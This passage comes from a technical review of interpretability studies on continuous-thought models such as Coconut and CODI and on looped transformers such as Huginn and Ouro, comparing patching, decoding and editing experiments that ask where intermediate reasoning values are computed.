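The last column of the table comes from runs on uncorrupted problems. Liang and Pan first stopped the answer position from attending to either marker or any of the thoughts, which lowered accuracy to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing. They then restored attention to one position at a time. Restoring attention to any one of the first four thoughts brought accuracy back to at least 80%, even though restoring thought 3 or 4 in a corrupted run had recovered nothing.

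A likely explanation is that the other thoughts contain different values in the two experiments. In the example, thought 4 holds the correct value 5 in both. When attention to the other thoughts is blocked, the answer position can read only thought 4. In the patching experiment, thoughts 1 to 3 still hold the corrupted value 9. If the answer position combines values from several thoughts, the 9 can outweigh the 5, and the answer stays at 14. Restoring thought 1 avoids this conflict because the later thoughts are then computed from the correct value.

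The same explanation fits the start marker. Restoring it repairs all the thoughts that follow, but the answer position can use almost nothing from the marker itself.

Several thoughts carry redundant copies of the intermediate value, but restoring one copy doesn't help if the others supply a wrong value. Liang and Pan conclude that the relevant computation happens at the start marker and the early thoughts, but their blocking results suggest that the answer position can then read the value from any of the first four thoughts.

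The explanation predicts a gradual decline, so it doesn't account for the drop in recovery from about 70% at thought 2 to zero at thought 3. The effect declined less abruptly in the copying test, where a state copied at thought 3 still affected about half of the cases. Restoring thoughts 3 to 6 together would show whether they have no influence in a corrupted run or are only outweighed by thoughts 1 and 2.

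### Longer calculations leave fewer readable steps

In the three-step version, the model usually formed both intermediate values in order, the first early in the thoughts and the second near the end marker. From four steps onwards, only the last one or two intermediate values could be decoded. In a five-step calculation, s_4 appeared in the early thoughts and s_5 towards the end, but neither s_2 nor s_3 could be decoded. The pattern persisted up to 31 steps, where changing the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 made little difference. If each thought performed one step, longer calculations should instead have filled more of the thoughts with intermediate values.

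Liang and Pan explain this by noting that multiplication modulo 50 can merge different values. For example, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, since 80 leaves a remainder of 30. Only five results are possible after that step, so the model needs very little information about what came before. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge values in this way, although some merge them only in pairs. In a long calculation, an average of about 0.7 steps follow the last merging one.

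With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier merges values, so the entire history matters. In that case, the last intermediate value could no longer be decoded either. On calculations with up to 32 inputs, CODI's accuracy was 8.7% with modulus 41, 44.0% with 50 and 91.1% with 48, which has many factors. The same small transformer trained to write out its steps scored 100% in all three cases. When Liang and Pan replaced multiplication with lookup tables, they found a similar contrast between tables that merged values and tables that did not.

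In this model, what the thoughts contain depends on how much of the history the answer requires. A researcher who expects thought 3 to contain step 3 would look for a value the model may never compute separately.

### Tasks that don't need the thoughts

Removing all the thoughts tests whether a model needs them, which is worth knowing before mapping what they contain. Aswal and colleagues did this with models based on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. They used ProsQA, a graph task where the model has to follow a chain of statements such as "every cat is a mammal" to the right category, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

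Their comparison includes a control that follows Coconut's training but replaces the thoughts with learned tokens. These tokens give the model extra positions for computation, but the model never feeds a hidden state back as input. A second control keeps the feedback but mixes the training stages. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
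|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Written reasoning | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |

On the graph task, Coconut and CODI perform as well without thoughts as with them. This undermines the popular account that Coconut's thoughts search several paths through the graph in parallel. The evidence for that account was that the model assigned more probability to the categories on the correct path with each additional thought, but Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the control without feedback. The patching results were consistent with the removal test, since restoring thoughts recovered nothing on this task, while restoring the question's positions recovered a great deal.

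Dilgren and Wiegreffe obtained a similar result by inserting the end marker early. On ProsQA and a second logic task, Coconut and CODI could almost always give the same answer without any thoughts. Such models still outperform models trained only to answer directly, but they attribute this advantage to training on written steps rather than to the thoughts. They trained networks that could answer directly, with written steps or with thoughts, so that all three modes learned from the same data. On the logic tasks, Coconut was equally accurate with thoughts and with direct answers, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

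On arithmetic, the thoughts clearly matter more, but the drop from 35.7% to 7.7% may overstate how much. At the end of its training, Coconut always had thoughts before the answer, so a question without any is an unfamiliar input. The mixed-stage control was more accurate without thoughts, at 39.1%. Coconut's first training stage uses written reasoning, so the control may have gone back to writing out its steps, which would explain why it scored close to the written-reasoning model.

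### Changing one thought at a time

Changing thoughts one at a time, rather than removing them all, can show whether some matter more than others. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced single thoughts with zeros in Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters. In several models, this changed 10 to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8K, but it mostly changed fewer than 10% on questions about everyday knowledge.

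The effect varied by thought and in several cases peaked in the middle of the sequence. It was larger in Coconut than in CODI, and smaller in larger models. A vector of zeros is an unnatural input, but replacing the thought with an average one gave a similar profile across the six thoughts. These percentages include wrong answers that became right, so they measure how sensitive the answer is to a thought, not how much the thought helps.

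Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, conclude instead that the early thoughts are "causal hubs" with an outsized influence on the answer. They studied models of 3 to 8 billion parameters but don't name the one behind these results:

| Change to the thoughts | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| All removed | 10.7% |
| All removed except the first | 8.7% |
| Early thought turned towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% |
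| Early thought moved to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |

The removal results give the hub claim little support, because keeping the first thought prevented only 2 of the 10.7 percentage points of change. The main evidence for the claim comes from the edits, which changed more answers than deleting every thought did. As with HyperDAS, such an edit may create an influence instead of finding one. Feedback also adds to the edit's effect by carrying a change to an early thought into all the later ones. The edits are useful in practice, though, since they raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in tests by Chang and colleagues.

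### A comparison with written reasoning

In written reasoning, each step mostly affects the step right after it. Li and colleagues measured this by changing the state at one step and forcing the model to give its answer at a later one. The influence of step t on step s was

W(t, s) = average of KL(P_s ‖ P_s after changing step t)

where P_s is the model's prediction of the correct answer's tokens when it answers at step s. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the change makes no difference to the predictions and grows as they move apart.

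Six steps form fifteen pairs, five of which are neighbours, so neighbouring steps would account for a third of the total influence if it were spread evenly. In the models with written reasoning, their share was at least 60%, so the steps formed something close to a chain. In Coconut and CODI, the share was clearly lower, and a change often had its largest effect several thoughts later. In Coconut, the strongest links frequently ran directly from early thoughts to the last one.

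These skips are surprising because each thought is the input to the next. One possible explanation is that a later thought can attend directly to an earlier one. Another is that the measurement registers only changes to the predicted answer, so a thought could pass an intermediate value to the next position with no measured effect there if that position doesn't yet favour an answer. Li and colleagues show that influence on the answer skips thoughts, but this doesn't establish that information does.

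*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) swapped whole reasoning sequences between questions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. With written reasoning from the wrong question, accuracy fell by 19 to 50 percentage points, and 53% to 75% of answers changed. With Coconut's continuous thoughts from the wrong question, accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points, and 8% to 23% of answers changed.

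Zhang and colleagues infer that the thoughts are mostly placeholders. This may be true of these models on this exam, but the models had learned to produce thoughts on a logic task, the same one where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found thoughts unnecessary. That training would not have taught them to use thoughts for questions about history or medicine. Repeating the exchange on arithmetic problems would be a fairer test.

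Written steps are not a perfect standard for locating information either. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patched the positions of the written reasoning with states from a run without any reasoning. They compared the drop in the answer's log-probability with the drop from patching an equal number of random other positions:

index = (D_reasoning − D_other) / (D_reasoning + D_other)

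If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.5. The index is set to 0 when the random positions mattered at least as much or when both drops were very small. In Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model trained specifically for reasoning, the index was above zero in about 13% of layers per question. It was above zero in fewer than 1% of layers in the larger phi-4 and in no layers in Qwen3-4B.

The model may have used the text even if patching has zero effect at some layer, because, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out, attention may already have moved the information to other positions before that layer. This may also be why exchanging written reasoning has such large effects, since the exchange replaces the text from the first layer onwards.

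### Evidence for readable steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe make the best case that continuous thoughts contain ordinary reasoning steps. They studied GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, only on arithmetic, because the thoughts matter there. They converted each thought into its ten highest-scoring words, then searched backwards from the answer for a complete correct solution, called a gold reasoning trace.

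For Carmen's question, the search starts with 70, looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and then looks for the numbers that produce each of them. In Coconut based on GPT-2 Small, "3" and "10" ranked second and third at one position, and "30" ranked first at the next. Two positions later, "5" and "8" ranked second and third, followed by "40" in first place and eventually "70".

When a model answered correctly, the search found a complete trace in 65 to 93% of cases, depending on the model. It found traces taken from other problems in only 2 to 8% of cases, with five attempts per question, so the ten-word lists were not so broad that any solution would fit.

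However, the search reached those high rates by counting every number in the question as available. When it had to find all the numbers in the thoughts, the rate fell to 65% for Coconut based on GPT-2 Small and to 8–17% for the other three models. So most of the models represent the results of the steps but not the numbers that go into them. This is less than a full written solution, but it includes the part of each step that later steps need.

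After wrong answers, the search found a correct trace in only 24 to 36% of cases. Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the gap between right and wrong answers as a sign that the models usually follow the traces. But part of the gap comes from the method, because the search begins with the correct answer, which is always present when the model is right. When the model was wrong, the correct answer was among the top ten words in only 47 to 56% of cases, so the search often failed at the first step.

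They also tested the decoded steps without relying on a known solution. If a thought holds 30 because the model multiplied 10 by 3, changing the number of crosswords in the question from 3 to 4 should change the 30 to 40. They tried three such changes for every step. In Coconut based on GPT-2 Small, they could assemble a trace for 93% of correct answers when they required each step to pass at least one test, and for 67% when they required each step to pass all three.

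These tests show that the thought responds to the question in the way the step predicts, but not that the answer depends on the thought, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. To test that, a researcher would have to change the 30 inside the thought and check whether the answer changes accordingly, as Liang and Pan did when they copied intermediate values between problems.

### Evidence for distributed computation

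The first reason to doubt that the model performs one step at each position comes from the controls. Aswal and colleagues decoded thoughts in a similar way and found correct intermediate results more often overall in the model with learned tokens and no feedback than in CODI. So these results can appear at a position without the feedback that supposedly produces them. In a three-layer transformer trained to answer directly, Liang and Pan could similarly decode each intermediate value at the position of the next input, although this pattern almost disappeared in a five-layer version.

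The order of the results also poorly matches the order of steps in a written solution. In every model Aswal and colleagues tested, the match between thought number and step number declined sharply over the sequence.

Their patching experiments on arithmetic point in the same direction. The corrupted run used a different question with a different answer, and the indirect effect was

IE = 1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted

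where each KL measures how far the run's predictions are from those of the clean run. Restoring any single thought had a small effect. Restoring all of them together had the largest effect of any patch in Coconut and CODI, larger even than restoring the whole question.

This result is compatible with both accounts. Restoring one thought would recover little if the model needed the value 30 from one thought and 40 from another. It would also recover little if each thought held part of a distributed representation, or a copy that the corrupted copies outweigh. A more decisive experiment would restore only the thoughts whose decoded values make up the solution. If this recovered as much as restoring all six, it would be strong causal evidence for the account of readable steps.

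In arithmetic, a thought's influence seems to be concentrated in a few directions of its vector, even if it is spread across positions. Aswal and colleagues used gradients to find a few directions to which the model's error was most sensitive. Removing these directions from the thoughts lowered accuracy on arithmetic, while removing an equal number of random ones did not. On the graph task, removing them had no effect, but amplifying them strongly could still change Coconut's answers, and did so more often than amplifying random directions. A large enough change to a thought can therefore affect the answer even when the model doesn't need that thought.

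What a researcher finds in a thought also depends on how they read it. Li and colleagues examined yes-or-no questions that a model sometimes answered one way and sometimes the other. The probabilities the model would assign to each answer favoured one side from the first thoughts. Using a second method to read the same states, they found substantial support for both answers until the last thought.

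The evidence that intermediate results in arithmetic can be read from continuous thoughts is stronger than the evidence that each result has a fixed position. The two-step calculation is the clearest case of a value that can be decoded and that the model has been shown to use, but even there several thoughts encode it.

That result comes from a three-layer model, and the other studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, usually with six thoughts. All these models learned from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts are readable. When Liang and Pan removed both the teacher's written steps and the term that compares teacher and student from CODI's training, the value could no longer be decoded from the thoughts. It could still be decoded when they removed only the comparison term.

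Model size also seems to matter more for Coconut than for CODI. From GPT-2 Small to the Llama model, the share of answers with a verified trace fell by up to 49 percentage points in Coconut and changed by no more than 8 points in CODI.

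## Looped models that recompute the same positions

A looped model can reason for longer without adding tokens or positions. It applies one block of transformer layers repeatedly, and each application, or loop, updates the hidden states at every position. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth-Linked Residual Tokens for Multimodal Retrieval and Generation*, write the update as

h^(k) = T(h^(k−1))

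where T is the shared block, h^(k) contains the states at all positions after loop k, and h^(0) contains the token embeddings. Coconut and CODI, by contrast, feed back only the last position's state and give it a new position.

Attention works as usual within a loop. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) points out that no attention connects one loop to an earlier one, so a loop can affect later loops only through the states it passes on. Looping adds no token positions, so a 100-token text still has 100 positions after 14 loops.

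Most experiments on full-size looped models use Ouro or Huginn. Ouro-2.6B applies its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn-3.5B loops a four-layer block between two opening and two closing layers, so a run with 16 loops applies 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) distinguishes carry loops like Ouro's, where the prompt enters only once, from re-read loops like Huginn's, which start from a random state and receive the prompt again in every loop.

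### The loop number as a third index

A map of a four-layer block over ten tokens has 40 cells, one for each combination of layer and position. If the model loops through the block 32 times, it computes 1,280 hidden states, and "layer 3, position 7" refers to 32 different vectors. The assumption that the model computes each state once per answer therefore holds only if each state is identified by its loop number as well as its layer and position.

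With that index added, the example resembles an ordinary 128-layer transformer whose weights repeat every four layers. The causal mask still applies in every loop. But loop numbers are easy to lose in practice. Wang and Reid (2026) warn in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that a standard recording tool keeps only the last loop's states and gives no error.

Many of the extra cells may be near-duplicates. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops and measured how the states changed. In Huginn and two others, each layer's state soon settled near its own fixed value, while Ouro's states kept drifting. Once a state has settled, copying it from one loop into the next should change very little. Blayney and colleagues mainly observed and decoded states, so their results don't show which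 states the answer depends on.

### Patching one loop or all of them

The effect of patching one loop may not last, because later loops recompute the same position. Suppose a model's state is a single number that starts at 0. Each loop halves the state and adds the prompt's contribution, which is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Run | After loop 1 | After loop 2 | After loop 3 | After loop 4 |
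|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean state restored after loop 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clean state restored after loop 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Clean state restored after every loop | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |

The indirect effect is 0.07 for the patch after loop 1, 0.47 for the one after loop 3, and 1 for the one held throughout. The value for loop 1 is low because later loops replaced most of the restored state with content from the corrupted prompt, not because that state lacked the information.

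If a patch in a single loop changes the answer, the patched state carried information that survived the remaining loops. If the answer doesn't change, the information may have been absent, or the model may have overwritten it. Reapplying the patch in every remaining loop prevents overwriting and tests whether the position can control the answer, but doesn't show which loop matters.

As in an ordinary transformer, restoring the final layer's state at the answer position necessarily restores the answer. In a carry loop, restoring all positions after any single loop also restores it, because nothing from the corrupted prompt remains. The informative patches leave some positions corrupted.

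Huginn overwrites its states. Partway through a 16-loop run, Wang and Reid changed one word of the prompt that the model re-reads. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the change came as late as loop 12, and the old answer faded from the states within about two loops. Not all looped models do this. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) found that small disturbances shrank in Huginn but not in the other four configurations tested.

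### Decoding Huginn's arithmetic

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for ordered reasoning steps in Huginn without patching it. They used short calculations such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7, and told the model to answer immediately. Huginn got only 19% of the full set right. For the main test, they kept 67 questions that it answered correctly and whose intermediate result and answer were different single digits.

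After each of 16 loops, Lu and colleagues converted the last position's state into vocabulary scores and tracked the ranks of the intermediate result, 6, and the answer, 7. Both rose quickly in the first loops, with the answer ahead, although the 6 should have risen first if the model calculated in steps. In most examples the order of the two numbers reversed around the sixth loop. This might mean that the model was re-evaluating its answer, but they left this open.

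The decoded tokens depended on the layer and the decoding method. Decoding the output of the block's fourth layer directly gave unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships", while passing the same state through Huginn's two closing layers first gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. The pattern was reversed at the first layer, where direct decoding gave numbers and decoding through the closing layers gave words such as "answer". Each method was therefore used at the layer where its output was most readable, and neither method showed ordered steps.

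This is limited evidence against stepwise reasoning, because they decoded only the last position. In 2 × 3 + 1, the model could compute the 6 at the token "3" without the 6 ever appearing at the last position. Huginn may also have done little multi-step reasoning. On the GSM8K word problems, its accuracy without written steps rose only from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, compared with 24.9% when it wrote out its reasoning.

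A model can also follow many steps without producing readable intermediate results. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) decoded a 30-million-parameter looped model. The model answered nearly all of a set of questions with up to ten steps, but the intermediate results never appeared in its vocabulary scores.

### Moving along a path, loop by loop

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) used a task with a known result at every step. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in random order and asks which node lies a certain number of steps from a starting node. They trained small looped models only on the final text, without showing them which nodes the path passes through.

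In a model with a four-layer block and eight loops, linear classifiers could decode, from the position just before the answer, the nodes of an eight-step path in order, roughly one per loop. Models with an eight-layer block and only four loops covered several nodes per loop, so the loop number matches the step number only when the model has enough loops.

The researchers then copied states between two prompts with the same cycle but different starting nodes. In each run, they patched two positions, the one just before the answer and the answer's first digit, after one chosen loop. On six-step paths, two of three trained models always gave the other prompt's answer when the patch came after loop 2 or later. The third did so only when the patch came after loop 6. Earlier patches may have failed because the original starting node was still available at its own position.

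These patches show that the two positions control the answer, but they don't show what information the positions hold. The output would have been the same whether they held the other prompt's starting node, its current node or its finished answer. A stricter test copied states between prompts with the same starting node but different cycles. If the state carried only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the receiving prompt's cycle. This happened in only one of five trained models, and in none of those with a two-layer block and 16 loops.

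Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the decoding method may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found so little in Huginn. In Sesodia and colleagues' own trained models, vocabulary scores tracked every step in only one model per number of loops, while classifiers decoded the steps in most models.

### A fixed position in one model and a moving one in another

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) varied both the position and the loop in their patches. Their main task gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow in order. They compared two kinds of small looped model: MR-Loop, which re-reads the prompt in every loop, and DR-Loop, which reads it once. The two also differ in training and other details, so differences between them can't be attributed to re-reading alone.

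In MR-Loop, the current entity stays at the marker where the model gives its answer, and attention from there moves one relation forward with each loop. Replacing the marker's state in a single loop with one from another question made the model apply the original question's next relation to the other question's entity. This happened in 100% of cases at step 5 and 95.2% at step 14, although training covered only 11 steps. Most of the models in *Inside the Loop* failed a similar test.

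In DR-Loop, the result of each step appears at the position of the relation that produced it, so the current entity moves along the sequence as the loops proceed. The researchers patched position 5 in every loop from the third to the last, using activations from a run with the same relations but a different starting entity. The expected new entity appeared at position 6 in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer changed accordingly in 73.4%. A map for this model would have to include the loop number to show where the current entity is, even though the tokens stay in place.

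The loop a state is taken from also affects whether the model can use what the state contains. DR-Loop took the state holding the second entity when it first became readable, and again five loops later. The right entity could still be read from the later state in 96.9% of cases. DR-Loop then copied each state to a later position for one loop and measured the probability of the entity that should come next. This probability was 0.650 with the fresh state and 0.038 with the older one. Adding one direction, estimated from the difference between fresh and older states, raised it to 0.698.

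### Changing which positions attention reads

The shared block has the same weights in every loop, but the states it receives can change what it does. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, tested this on graph models that follow a path of eight links in six loops. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained linear maps that transform the state at each position before one extra loop. With one map, the extra loop advanced the answer by one link in 99.6% of cases, and with another it advanced the answer by two links in 98.2%.

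They then patched attention patterns, the weights that determine which positions a token reads from, and left the content at those positions unchanged. Copying the second layer's patterns at all positions from a two-link run into a one-link run raised the share of two-link answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse patch raised the share of one-link answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

Another experiment separated where a head reads from what it finds there. Suppose node C leads to D in one graph and to E in another, and a head reads C's link. Copying the head's attention pattern from the first run into the second should produce E, while copying its output should produce D. Patching at the answer position produced these results in 77.8% and 80.9% of cases, respectively. In a fine-tuned version of Ouro-2.6B, the corresponding figures were 71.1% and 93.8%. The patched pattern therefore determines where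 the head reads, while the content comes from the receiving run.

To check whether the trained map had created a new ability, Wu and colleagues fitted the same kind of map to models trained to advance exactly one link per loop. In these models, the map could produce one-link steps in 100% of cases but two-link steps in only 13.2%, compared with 50.5% in models trained only on the final answer. The map therefore seems to depend on what the block has learned, although the researchers had chosen the graph models for the patching experiments because those models already advanced at different speeds.

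### Reading and editing Ouro and Huginn

Wang and Reid extended the Jacobian lens, which reads a hidden state through its average effect on later states, to Ouro and Huginn. When they used Ouro's final output as the lens's target, they could read mostly punctuation from the first three loops. They could read much more with lenses that targeted the end of each loop. For a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the first loop's states gave words such as "footwear", and "Italy" appeared from the second loop on.

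Ouro's training made the state at the end of every loop predict the next token. Wang and Reid argue that each loop therefore turns its content into a form close to the output, and that the next loop has to rebuild concepts such as "Italy" from that form. Huginn's training did not explicitly require this. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lenses together could read "Tokyo" from the second or third loop to the end, but each one could read it only in the one or two loops before its own target.

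They also edited the states by exchanging one concept's direction for another's, and counted how often the answer changed to match. The edits applied at every token position, so they compare loops but not positions. These are the results for Ouro, with 48 trials per category:

| Loops edited | Countries | Months | Animals | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38% |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 21% |
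| 3 only | – | – | – | 29% |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 25% |

The total includes a fourth category, numbers, where no edit worked. When an edit to loop 2 failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th after that loop but fell to 44th by the end, while the original answer returned to first. Edits to loop 4 failed because the original answer already ranked first and a single loop couldn't displace it.

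Wang and Reid conclude that an edit to Ouro must continue through every remaining loop. This holds for months and animals, but for countries, editing in one loop worked almost as well as editing in three. They note that the directions for countries differ more from each other than those for months do.

The later loops' ability to repair a change also depends on its size. Removing one concept's direction in loop 2 left all 42 previously correct answers correct, but removing ten directions there left only 6 correct. Replacing a complete hidden state is a larger change still, so Ouro's recovery from narrow edits doesn't imply that it would undo an ordinary activation patch.

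In Huginn, editing only the last group of loops changed 25 of 192 answers, as many as editing the last three groups together. Editing only the second-to-last group changed 5 answers. This fits the prompt exchange, where traces of the old answer lasted only about two loops.
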